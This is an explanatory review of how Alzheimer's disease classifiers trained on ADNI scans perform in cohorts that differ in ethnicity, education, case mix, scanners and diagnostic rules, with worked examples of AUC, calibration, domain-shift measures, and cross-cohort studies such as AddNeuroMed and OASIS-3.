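# How Alzheimer's classifiers trained on ADNI perform in ethnically different cohorts

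## ADNI, the classifiers trained on it, and why a second cohort can differ

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease that usually damages memory first and other mental abilities later. It is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of mental function severe enough to end independent living. For about two decades, researchers have trained machine-learning models called classifiers to recognise the disease in brain scans. Most were trained on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that shares its scans and clinical records with researchers around the world. Its participants are mostly white and mostly well educated. Researchers therefore have to test whether a classifier trained on data from these participants also works for patients in Japan, Argentina or India, or for Black and Hispanic patients in the United States. A single accuracy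 figure from a new country does not settle this, because the new patients usually differ from ADNI's participants in more than ethnicity.

### What a scan shows and what a diagnosis means

Structural MRI shows the brain's anatomy, including the shrinkage, or atrophy, that occurs in Alzheimer's disease. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists widening of the fluid-filled ventricles and loss of tissue in the hippocampus (a structure essential for forming memories) and the amygdala among the changes that often precede noticeable decline. FDG-PET scans track a radioactive form of glucose through the brain, and regions that the disease has damaged take up less of it. Neither sign is specific to Alzheimer's disease, since ageing, strokes and other dementias also shrink the brain or lower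 its use of glucose.

Two proteins reflect the disease more directly: amyloid, which accumulates in plaques between nerve cells, and tau, which forms tangles inside them. PET tracers, spinal fluid tests and, more recently, blood tests can detect both, so they serve as biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disease process. *Contributions of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative to advancing AD research* (Veitch, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 90 ADNI participants who crossed the threshold for a positive amyloid scan at some point in 20 years. Their amyloid began to change about five years before they crossed the threshold. Hippocampal volume and cortical thickness began to fall about a year later, some four years before the scan counted as positive. Tau in the spinal fluid rose just before participants crossed the threshold, and their thinking and memory declined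 shortly afterward.

That order is an average. Veitch and colleagues note that when researchers staged ADNI participants by both biomarkers and symptoms, only about a third followed the course expected from Alzheimer's pathology alone. Most of the others had symptoms either milder or worse than expected from their biomarkers.

Because of this looseness, it matters which kind of diagnosis a classifier has learned. A clinical diagnosis rests on symptoms, an interview and memory tests. A biomarker-based diagnosis rests on evidence of amyloid or tau. Under the Alzheimer's Association's 2024 criteria, an abnormal result on a sufficiently accurate test is enough, even in a person without symptoms. ADNI's labels are clinical. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024) reports that accurate diagnosis in living patients was not feasible when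 the study started, and that the study set no biomarker criteria for entry. Amyloid PET became available during the first year. About 25% of the participants with mild dementia and 45% of those with mild cognitive impairment turned out to be amyloid-negative, while more than a third of the normal group was positive.

A classifier that reproduced ADNI's labels perfectly would also reproduce the expert clinicians' mistakes. When a classifier disagrees with a label, it may sometimes be right about the underlying biology. The same is true in any second cohort whose doctors diagnosed without biomarkers. If one cohort has clinical labels and the other has amyloid-confirmed labels, accuracy is measured against a different target in each.

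### The study and its participants

ADNI began in 2004 as a partnership of public funders and industry to find out which scans and tests track Alzheimer's well enough to use in drug trials. Its sites follow common protocols for scanning, spinal fluid analysis and memory testing so that their data are comparable, and ADNI releases the results almost as soon as they come in. Veitch and colleagues count more than 26,000 investigators in 169 countries who have used the database, and over 7,000 publications. Other studies have adopted the scanning protocol, which makes their images easier to compare with ADNI's.

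ADNI labels participants as having Alzheimer's dementia (AD), having mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or being cognitively normal (CN). MCI means a measurable problem, usually with memory, in a person who still manages daily life. In the first phase, ADNI1, the labels were based mainly on three instruments. On the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point screening test, CN and MCI participants had to score 24 to 30 and those with dementia 20 to 26. On the Clinical Dementia Rating, an interview-based scale, they needed 0 for CN, 0.5 for MCI and 0.5 or 1 for dementia. The third instrument was a short story that participants had to retell after a delay, for up to 25 points. Its cut-offs depended on schooling, which is therefore part of how the labels are defined. A score of 7 counted as impaired for a person with 16 years of education and as normal for a person with 12.

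Later phases changed these boundaries. ADNIGO, from 2010, added people with milder memory loss ("early MCI"). ADNI2 recruited people who performed normally but complained about their memory, and ADNI3, from 2016, grouped such people with the other normal participants. Aisen and colleagues' figures for each phase show how much the study's make-up changed.

| Phase | Participants | Dementia at entry | Mean age | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic or Latino |
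|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI1 | 819 | 23.0% | 75.2 | 93.0% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| ADNIGO | 131 | 0% | 71.5 | 91.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| ADNI2 | 790 | 19.1% | 72.7 | 92.3% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| ADNI3 | 692 | 10.5% | 70.7 | 78.3% | 15.2% | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| All, with the first 50 of ADNI4 | 2,482 | 17.1% | 72.9 | 87.9% | 7.8% | 2.6% | 5.0% |

American surveys record race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, so the categories overlap. *Characterization of Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia among Community-Dwelling Mexican Americans* (O'Bryant, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) puts the non-Hispanic white share of ADNI participants at about 90%. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative-4 (ADNI-4) Engagement Core* (Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues, 2024) gives about 87% for the 2,286 people enrolled before the current phase. Only 16% of those people had 12 years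 of schooling or less, and the average across the study is 16 years, the usual total for an American with a bachelor's degree. Many published classifiers used only the early phases, so the white share of their training data was higher than the overall figure.

ADNI is fairly typical in this respect. Across 719 American imaging studies in the systematic review *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA*, the median share of white participants was 88.9%. Another American dataset picked at random would probably have much the same problem.

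ADNI4, which began enrolling in 2023, aims to recruit more people from underrepresented populations, defined as ethnic and racial minorities, people with 12 years of schooling or less, and rural residents. At least half of the new clinic participants should come from these groups. The study plans to have up to 1,500 participants at clinical sites, with 500 to 750 of them new and a similar number continuing from ADNI3. It also plans to screen at least 20,000 people with an online questionnaire and test the blood of about 4,000 of them, from whom sites can draw candidates. Rivera Mindt and colleagues describe outreach staff who work with community organisations, testing in Spanish, and payment for the relatives who accompany participants. The entry rules are also looser. Lumbar puncture is now optional, and vascular disease in the brain excludes fewer people, which matters because earlier rules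 on accompanying illnesses had disproportionately excluded minority volunteers.

Published enrolment counts for this phase are early and small. By 11 April 2024 it had 35 new clinic participants, 21 of them (60%) from underrepresented populations. Of those 21, 18 belonged to ethnic or racial minorities and five had little schooling, with two people in both groups. Nobody came from a rural area. *Community-Engaged Research Methods and Preliminary Findings* (Monteiro, Amaza and colleagues, 2025) reports that enrolment had exceeded the goal by January 2025 but gives no number. An earlier version of ADNI's web page on the phase gave a target of 50 to 60%, while the 2026 version gives only the planned total. A sub-study with its own protocol (ADNI, 2025) aims to add up to 200 people with little schooling, low income or poor health insurance. Only about half of them are expected to have brain scans,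 so the gain for image classifiers will be modest. For now, models described as trained on ADNI have almost always been trained on its earlier phases, which had a higher share of white participants.

### From one scan to a score

These classifiers have two main tasks. The easier one, AD against CN, is to separate people who already have dementia from healthy volunteers. The harder one is to predict MCI conversion, meaning which people with MCI will progress to dementia within a stated period, often three years. Researchers call those who progress "progressive" and the rest "stable". The second task has more clinical value because doctors rarely need software to tell a person with obvious dementia from a healthy one. But its labels are less reliable, because they depend on the length of follow-up and on who drops out.

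*Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data* (Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed, 2025) describes the usual stages between a scan and a classifier's answer. A raw MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, or voxels, each with a brightness value. Software first evens out brightness that drifts across the image for technical reasons, then removes the skull and scalp. It aligns the brain to a standard template and warps it so that each coordinate marks the same anatomical spot in everyone. It then divides the tissue into grey matter, white matter and fluid, and rescales the brightness to reduce differences between scanners. A PET scan must also be corrected for head movement and aligned with the same person's MRI.

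After that, some models take the whole brain voxel by voxel, while others take small patches or a table of measurements for regions such as the hippocampus. Developers often cut the volume into flat slices, which saves computing power but loses some of the three-dimensional context. Training adjusts the model's parameters until scans labeled AD tend to get high scores and scans labeled CN tend to get low ones. A new person's scan then goes through the same steps and gets a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.72 and the developers have set the threshold at 0.5, the output is "AD".

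Some models use memory scores as well as images, which can make a high accuracy misleading. ADNI based its labels partly on the MMSE and the Clinical Dementia Rating, so a model that receives these scores as inputs partly relearns how the labels were defined. Xu and Costen call this problem label circularity in *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers*.

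The proper test of a finished model is external validation, which means running it on people from a study that played no part in building it. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues ran openly available models on scans from OASIS and found that they generalised less well to this new cohort, even though OASIS, like ADNI, is an American collection.

### How to measure success

Sensitivity is the share of patients the classifier correctly labels as patients, and specificity is the share of controls it correctly labels as healthy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and it is more informative than plain accuracy when one group is much larger. In ADNI3, where 10.5% of participants entered with dementia, a classifier that labelled everyone "no dementia" would have an accuracy of almost 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

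All three figures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

A made-up example with five patients and five controls shows how the measures can give different results. In the source cohort, where the model was built, the lowest-scoring patient (0.40) scores below the highest-scoring control (0.45). The patient scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible patient-control pairs, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. Suppose that in the target cohort, the new one, a different scanner makes every brain look somewhat more shrunken and raises every score by 0.20.

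| | Source cohort | Target cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' scores | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60 |
| Controls' scores | 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.58, 0.53, 0.45, 0.30 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity at 0.5 | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity at 0.5 | 100% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | 90% | 70% |

The AUC is unchanged because it depends only on the order of the ten people, which has stayed the same. But three of the five healthy people now score above 0.5 and would receive a false alarm. Moving the threshold to 0.7 would restore the original performance exactly, but choosing that threshold requires data from the new cohort, usually with diagnoses. If a paper reports only the AUC in a new country, the model may therefore still fail there when used with its original threshold.

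Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 people a score of 0.7, about 70 of them have the disease. In the example, the uniform rise of 0.20 removes any calibration the model had, but the AUC again does not change.

### Three ways in which cohorts shift

Such differences are called domain shift. Let X be the input, such as the volumes of brain regions, and Y the diagnosis. P(X) describes how often each input occurs in a cohort, P(Y) how common each diagnosis is, and P(Y|X) how probable a diagnosis is given an input. Huang and colleagues define a domain by its set of possible inputs, P(X) and P(Y|X). Domain shift occurs when any of these differs between the source and target domains. Researchers distinguish three forms.

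In covariate shift, P(X) changes. For example, if the target cohort is ten years older than the source, small hippocampi are more common in it. If P(Y|X) stays the same, a model that had learned that relation perfectly would still give correct probabilities. Real models learn it well only where they had plenty of examples, and their predictions are less reliable elsewhere. Scanners are the textbook cause of covariate shift, but they can also change P(Y|X). If a scanner makes every hippocampus measure 5% too small, small readings become more common, and each reading corresponds to a larger true volume than before.

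Label shift is a change in P(Y) while each diagnostic group continues to look the same on a scan. Conversion from MCI offers a good case. In ADNI1, Aisen and colleagues report, about 16% of participants with MCI progressed to dementia each year. At a steady rate that comes to about 41% in three years. Published rates elsewhere run from 5 to 20% a year, and at 5% only 14% would convert in the same time. Take a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both places. Among 1,000 people at the ADNI1 rate it flags 328 true converters and 118 others, so 74% of its warnings are right. At the lower rate it flags 112 true converters and 172 others, and 39% are right. Its sensitivity, specificity and AUC are all unchanged, but a patient who receives the warning should draw a quite different conclusion from it. (By Bayes' rule P(Y|X) has changed too, but only because P(Y) did, so a correction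 for the new base rate can repair it.)

Concept shift means that the same input goes with a different probability of the diagnosis in another cohort. One cause is a difference in diagnostic rules. O'Bryant and colleagues used data from the Health and Aging Brain Study–Health Disparities (HABS-HD), which recruits Mexican American and non-Hispanic white adults from the community. Participants in HABS-HD can be diagnosed with MCI after one poor result on any test in the battery, if they also have a complaint and a mild functional rating. ADNI requires poor story recall. A woman who is slow at attention tests but retells the story well could therefore have MCI in HABS-HD but could not enter ADNI under that label, even though her scan would be the same.

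Differences in biology and in how patients reach a specialist can also produce concept shift. Bolton, Dilworth-Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in amyloid PET positivity based on ethnoracial group and social determinants*, analysed amyloid scans of 5,757 American patients with MCI or dementia. The odds of a positive scan were 28% lower in Black patients and 22% lower in Latinx patients than in everyone else, about 90% of whom were white. If the input is a specialist's finding of cognitive impairment and the output is the presence of amyloid, the relation between them differs by group. The main comparison did not adjust for age or severity. None of the social factors the researchers measured explained the gap, and its cause is still unknown.

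Statistical tests can measure some of these shifts, and correction methods can reduce some of them. This is especially true of covariate shift, because two sets of scans can be compared without diagnoses. Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies and found that most dealt with technical differences, such as scanners, and fewer with differences between sites. Robustness across populations, including ethnic groups, received much less attention.

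### Case mix and ethnicity

Even with identical scanners and diagnostic rules, one cohort can be easier to classify than another because of its case mix, which is its make-up by age, severity and type of control. A crude measurement of the hippocampus separates people with advanced dementia, who have lost a great deal of brain tissue, from healthy 60-year-olds, who have lost little. Patients' and controls' measurements overlap when the patients are mildly affected and the controls are the same age. Classification is harder still when the controls have another brain disease or came to a memory clinic because they were worried.

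ADNI's dementia patients have mild disease, which makes them difficult to classify. But its first-phase controls had no memory complaints, and the study excludes most other neurological diseases, so patients and controls differ more clearly than they would in a clinic. A target cohort can therefore be easier or harder to classify than ADNI, and a model may maintain its AUC abroad only because the patients there were sicker. Researchers would need to compare patients of similar age and severity before crediting the model for that result.

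Ethnicity is a social category, so an MRI scan does not record it directly. Ethnic groups differ in ancestry, schooling, vascular disease, diabetes, income and access to doctors, all of which can affect the brain, the diagnosis or the chance of entering a study. These differences vary from country to country, so a classifier that works for Hispanic participants in Texas may not work for Argentine participants in Buenos Aires.

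The Mexican American participants in HABS-HD differed from the non-Hispanic white participants in several ways. At every diagnostic level, they had less schooling and more diabetes, and fewer carried the APOE ε4 gene variant, the strongest common genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's disease. Those with MCI were also younger, and their scans showed less atrophy. Both groups had the same scanner and diagnostic procedure, so neither can explain the difference in atrophy. Age might explain part of it, and so might causes of impairment other than Alzheimer's disease. Whatever the cause, a classifier trained on the amount of atrophy that accompanies MCI in white Americans would probably miss some Mexican Americans with MCI.

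ADNI's participants have had a lot of schooling, which may matter because education is linked to brain structure. Veitch and colleagues cite work in which higher education was associated with a median delay of 1.9 years in the onset of atrophy, and a study across Latin America and the United States that linked less education to lower grey matter volume. They caution that it remains unclear whether such social factors cause the differences directly. Access to care can also make cohorts differ. Bolton and colleagues point out that Black and Latinx Americans more often receive a late diagnosis or none. In their sample, 48% of Black and 45% of Latinx patients already had dementia at enrolment, against 31% of the rest. A cohort of patients who arrive late has more severe cases, so a classifier might score better on it than on ADNI without being any fairer.

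## Measuring the difference between two cohorts: ADNI and AddNeuroMed

AddNeuroMed was a European study of Alzheimer's disease whose organisers aligned its scanning and clinical procedures with ADNI's. It had sites in Finland, Britain, Italy, France, Poland and Greece, according to *Alzheimer's disease biomarker discovery using in silico literature mining and clinical validation*. *Dysregulated expression levels of APH1B in peripheral blood* reports that its doctors diagnosed AD by the same clinical criteria as ADNI's. Moving a model from ADNI to AddNeuroMed therefore involves fewer procedural differences than most moves between cohorts, but the participants in the two studies were quite different.

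### A risk model in two cohorts

In *Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models*, Birkenbihl, Emon and colleagues (2020) tested a model that estimates the risk that a person who is CN or has MCI will be diagnosed with dementia over the following years. The model consists of boosted decision trees, which are many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each added during training to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The original version was trained on 924 ADNI participants, 252 of whom (27%) developed dementia within 96 months. Its inputs included PET scans and many genetic variants.

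AddNeuroMed had not collected all of these inputs, so the researchers trained a reduced model on ADNI using 32 of them. Most were volumes of brain regions, which they measured in both cohorts with the same software. The rest included age, APOE ε4 status, the baseline diagnosis, the MMSE and the "sum of boxes", a finer version of the Clinical Dementia Rating that runs from 0 to 18.

The model was scored with Harrell's C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur at different times. It is the share of pairs of people in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who developed dementia first, counting only pairs in which that order is known. In cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding out some ADNI participants and testing on them, the original model reached about 0.86 and the reduced one about 0.83. On 244 participants from AddNeuroMed, a European cohort, the reduced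 model scored 0.81. The drop from changing cohorts was therefore about 0.02, smaller than the drop of about 0.03 from removing inputs.

In any case, a loss of 0.02 is too small to interpret, because only 30 of the 244 Europeans developed dementia. If we treat the C-index as an ordinary AUC, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. The result is therefore consistent with the model performing somewhat better in Europe than in ADNI, or a good deal worse.

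### Comparing variables one by one

The simplest way to compare two cohorts is one variable at a time. Birkenbihl and colleagues did this for the 200 variables that both studies recorded. For each variable, they calculated the difference between the cohorts with a 95% confidence interval and called the difference significant if the interval excluded zero. Among 200 comparisons, about ten would pass that test by chance even if the cohorts came from the same population. The researchers therefore widened the intervals with Bonferroni's method, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons.

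After this correction, 48 variables differed between the two cohorts' controls, 136 between their MCI groups and 138 between their dementia groups. The cohorts' basic characteristics were as follows.

| Diagnosis | Cohort | Mean age | Women | Years of education | No copy of APOE ε4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN | ADNI | 74.8 | 49.9% | 16.3 | 74.9% |
| CN | AddNeuroMed | 74.5 | 59.4% | 12.3 | 74.6% |
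| MCI | ADNI | 73.0 | 40.9% | 15.9 | 49.7% |
| MCI | AddNeuroMed | 76.0 | 54.7% | 10.0 | 60.4% |
| Dementia | ADNI | 75.0 | 44.7% | 15.2 | 33.5% |
| Dementia | AddNeuroMed | 78.6 | 62.9% | 9.4 | 45.7% |

The gap in education is striking: four years among the controls and almost six among the patients.

The number of significant differences is a poor measure of how much two cohorts differ, though, because it depends on how many people the researchers compare. When Birkenbihl and colleagues drew random subsamples of 147 people with MCI from each cohort, they found 67 differences on average instead of 136, even though the underlying populations were the same. The standardised difference, which is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, is a better measure for a single variable because it does not grow with sample size.

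### Looking at comparable people

Birkenbihl and colleagues also tested the model on the Europeans who most resembled ADNI's participants, using propensity score matching to find them. This method uses logistic regression to estimate each person's propensity score, which is the probability that they belong to ADNI rather than AddNeuroMed, given a few chosen variables. It then pairs each ADNI participant with an AddNeuroMed participant who has a similar score and excludes anyone left unpaired.

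Matching on age, sex, education and APOE ε4 made patients in the two cohorts more alike in other ways. For people with MCI, the average number of significant differences between cohorts was 23 after matching, compared with 67 in random subsamples of the same size. Matching made little difference for controls, with an average of 22 compared with 26. Education still differed after matching, probably in part because the researchers matched people whose scores were up to one standard deviation apart. They cite earlier work in which a tolerance that wide removed about 75% of the initial imbalance, while a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations removed 98%.

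To test the model, Birkenbihl and colleagues also matched the cohorts on the MMSE. This left an average of 164 Europeans with MRI scans, 20 of whom developed dementia, and the C-index rose to about 0.88. The researchers take this as evidence that differences in sampling affect performance. They may well be right, but the same model reached 0.83 within ADNI, and if matching had only removed the differences from ADNI, the score should have returned to about that level. Perhaps the matched Europeans were easier to rank than ADNI's participants, or the high score was due to chance. The researchers repeated the matching 100 times and call the improvement significant, but every repetition drew on the same 30 people who developed dementia, so the repetitions cannot measure how much the result would vary in a new sample.

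### Training a classifier to tell the cohorts apart

Comparing variables separately can miss a difference in how they are related. For example, two cohorts may have the same average age and the same average hippocampal volume, while the volume falls faster with age in one of them. A classifier trained on all the variables together to predict a person's cohort, rather than their diagnosis, can detect such a difference.

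Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, trained a classifier to identify which of 17 collections of brain scans, including ADNI and OASIS, a healthy participant came from. Using brain volumes and cortical thicknesses, it was right 71.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. A classifier given only age and sex was right 37.9% of the time, so these two characteristics cannot account for all of the difference between the collections.

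For two cohorts, researchers often convert the classifier's error into a number called the proxy A-distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the calculation:

1. Pool the people from both cohorts, ignore their diagnoses, and label each person 0 for source or 1 for target.
2. Train a classifier on part of this pool to predict the label.
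3. Measure its error rate, e, on the rest.
4. Calculate 2(1 − 2e).

If the cohorts are the same size and the classifier can only guess, its error rate e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it makes no mistakes, the distance is 2.

Even very similar cohorts can be far apart on this scale. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (Glocker, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) compared 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, matched for age and sex. Both studies had used 3-tesla scanners from the same manufacturer with very similar settings. After standard cleaning of the images, a classifier could still tell which study an image came from with 97 to 99% accuracy, which corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 1.88 to 1.95.

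Glocker and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex, to measure how much the difference between cohorts reduced accuracy. A classifier trained on UK Biobank was right for 78% of the people in Cam-CAN, compared with 81% for one trained within Cam-CAN. In a second version, the software also scaled and stretched the brains to fit a common template, which removed size as a clue to sex. Accuracy was then 62% for the UK Biobank classifier and 78% for the local one. The cohorts were almost perfectly distinguishable in both versions, yet the loss of accuracy was about 3 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second. A classifier trained to tell cohorts apart can use any difference between the scans, including differences that don't affect the task the researchers care about.

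Ganin and colleagues quote a theorem that sets an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target cohort. The limit is the sum of its error in the source cohort, the distance between the cohorts, some terms for sample size, and a term β. The term β is at least as large as the smallest combined error that any single classifier of the chosen type could achieve on the two cohorts. If doctors in the two places give different diagnoses to people with identical scans, β is large even if the distance is small. When the distance is 1.88, the limit exceeds 100%, so any error rate would satisfy it.

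### Maximum mean discrepancy

Another common measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), does not require a trained classifier. It starts from a kernel, a function that turns two people's measurements into a similarity score. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, the score is 1 for identical measurements and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula, which in words is:

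MMD² = average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 between two people from the source, 0.76 between two from the target, and 0.70 between one from each. Then MMD² is 0.80 + 0.76 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.16. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines MMD equivalently as the largest gap between the cohorts' averages that any function in a restricted family can produce.

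Samples from the same population will differ a little by chance. To judge whether an MMD of 0.16 is more than that, researchers can shuffle the cohort labels many times, recalculate the MMD each time and see how often it is at least 0.16. The MMD also depends on the kernel, especially on how quickly similarity falls with distance, which is often set using the median distance between all pairs of people. MMDs from papers that used different inputs or settings are therefore not comparable.

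### Calibration intercept and slope

When applied to scans, the proxy A-distance and MMD compare only the inputs, so they cannot detect concept shift. To detect it, researchers need to compare the model's predictions with actual diagnoses.

A standard way to do so is to fit a line to the log-odds, which are the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

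Here b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. If it is 0.5, the predictions are too extreme: people with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average.

About 12% of the European participants tested in AddNeuroMed developed dementia, compared with 27% of the ADNI participants used to train the model, although the length of follow-up differed. A crude model that assigned every AddNeuroMed participant the ADNI rate of 27% would predict more than twice as many cases as occurred, and its calibration intercept would be about −1.0. A better model would adjust for the AddNeuroMed participants' own characteristics, but a C-index of 0.81, like an AUC, does not measure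 whether it adjusted enough.

### Splitting a loss of performance into parts

If a model performs worse in a target cohort that is also younger, researchers can estimate how much of the loss comes from age by asking how the model would have performed in the source cohort if its participants had been the same ages as the target cohort's.

In an invented example, a model detects 90% of patients over 75 and 70% of younger patients in the source cohort. Patients over 75 make up 70% of patients in the source cohort and 30% in the target cohort.

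| | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Source, as observed | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Source, with the target's age mix | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Target, as observed | | 0.70 |

The age mix accounts for 0.08 of the total loss of 0.14, and the other 0.06 remains unexplained. Age matters only because the model's errors depend on it. If sensitivity had been 80% at every age, the difference in age would have had no effect. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls such variables prediction error modifiers.

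The same calculation can be done by weighting each source patient by how common that type of patient is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. Older patients get a weight of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and younger ones 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. With several variables, researchers can estimate the weights from a cohort classifier. If the cohorts are the same size and the classifier gives a source patient a 75% probability of belonging to the target, that patient's weight is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

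Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few people have large weights. In the example, 100 reweighted source patients provide about as much information as 57 ordinary ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common compromise in which the weights are shrunk towards 1, making the result more stable but the correction incomplete.

Reweighting fails if the cohorts barely overlap. If a classifier can identify the cohort from a scan with near certainty, a few people get enormous weights and everyone else gets almost none. Researchers can still reweight by age or MMSE score, where the cohorts do overlap, but not by everything in the scan. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles limited overlap by splitting the drop in performance into three parts. One comes from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, measured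 only on the kinds of cases that occur in both cohorts. The other two come from the differences between each cohort's own mix of cases and this shared mix.

Such analyses can give quite different results for different models. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a model that predicted hospital readmission did worse on patients with heart failure than on patients in general, mainly because of covariate shift. A model that predicted public health insurance did worse in Louisiana than in Nebraska, mainly because the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, and income contributed most to the drop. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) found that, in datasets with natural concept shift, correcting for label shift explained less than a quarter of the loss on average.

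The unexplained 0.06 in the example is simply whatever age does not account for, including any effect of severity, scanner or diagnostic rules.

### ADNI and OASIS-3 in both directions

Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026) show in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* that the loss between two American cohorts can be large. They used data from 1,237 people in ADNI and 662 in OASIS-3, a collection from Washington University's Alzheimer's research centre. They trained models to predict how much each person's sum of boxes and MMSE score would change per year, then tested each model in its own cohort and in the other.

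The main measure was R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains. A model that predicts the test cohort's average for everyone has an R² of 0, and a worse model has a negative R². The table shows the results for the sum of boxes. "Other data" includes test scores, diagnosis, age and genes, and the last column gives the average squared error of the model that used all the data.

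| Trained on | Tested on | R², MRI only | R², other data only | R², both | Squared error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | OASIS-3 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| ADNI | OASIS-3 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Models that used all the data lost 17 to 45% of their R² in the other cohort across both outcomes. The ADNI model that used only MRI measurements did slightly worse in OASIS-3 than predicting the average.

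For either test cohort, training on the other cohort raised the squared error by 0.05. This suggests a more even result than the R² column, where ADNI looks like the worse cohort to train on. R² compares the error with the variation in the test cohort, and people in OASIS-3 varied less in how fast they declined, so the same rise in error lowers R² more there.

Participants in the two cohorts were about the same age. They differed in education by only half a year, which is statistically significant in samples this large but less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The diagnoses differed far more. ADNI had 607 participants with MCI, while OASIS-3 had 12. Most OASIS-3 participants were healthy, and not all of those with dementia had Alzheimer's disease. ADNI participants also declined faster.

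Hüppi and colleagues tried to correct for this last difference by selecting test participants so that their rates of decline matched those in the training cohort. This reduced the absolute errors but lowered R² for models trained on OASIS-3, while for models trained on ADNI the errors grew and R² mostly rose. They conclude that the different rates of decline cannot be the whole explanation. Sample size was not the explanation either, since performance levelled off before 600 training participants. They did not match the cohorts on age, sex or ethnicity, and they note that doing so might have given a different result.

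Such losses do not reliably increase with geographical distance. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* compares several models that estimate a person's current MMSE score. The best model's estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.63 in held-out ADNI participants and 0.67 in AIBL, an Australian cohort. In OASIS-3, a US cohort, no model exceeded about 0.30. The paper attributes this to OASIS-3 having few people with MCI and many with AD.

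### When two differences always occur together

Matching and reweighting work for a variable such as education because the cohorts overlap. AddNeuroMed's participants had less schooling on average, but some had as much as people in ADNI. Ethnicity and scanner may not overlap at all. Suppose everyone in the source cohort is white and had a scan on machine A, and everyone in the target cohort is Japanese and had a scan on machine B. The average hippocampus in the target measures 0.3 cm³ smaller. Let p be the effect of the population and m the effect of the machine. The data establish only that

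p + m = −0.3

The whole difference could come from the machine or from the population. The population effect could also be −0.5, with a machine effect of +0.2 offsetting part of it. All of these explanations fit the data equally well. More participants would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two effects, but the effects are not identifiable, meaning that no statistic calculated from these two cohorts can separate them.

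To create an extreme case, Glocker and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sex using all the women from Cam-CAN and all the men from UK Biobank. Its accuracy was 95 to 99%, compared with 80 to 83% when both studies contributed women and men equally. With the sexes split by study, the classifier could get the right answer by recognising the scanner, and a reader could not tell this from its accuracy.

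Less extreme versions of this problem are common. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) examined an American study that scanned children at 21 sites, and found that nearly every demographic characteristic differed between sites. Analysts cannot identify the effect of the site unless they account for those characteristics. Statistical corrections for scanners have the same problem. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) warns that one widely used method can remove biological differences as if they were site effects.

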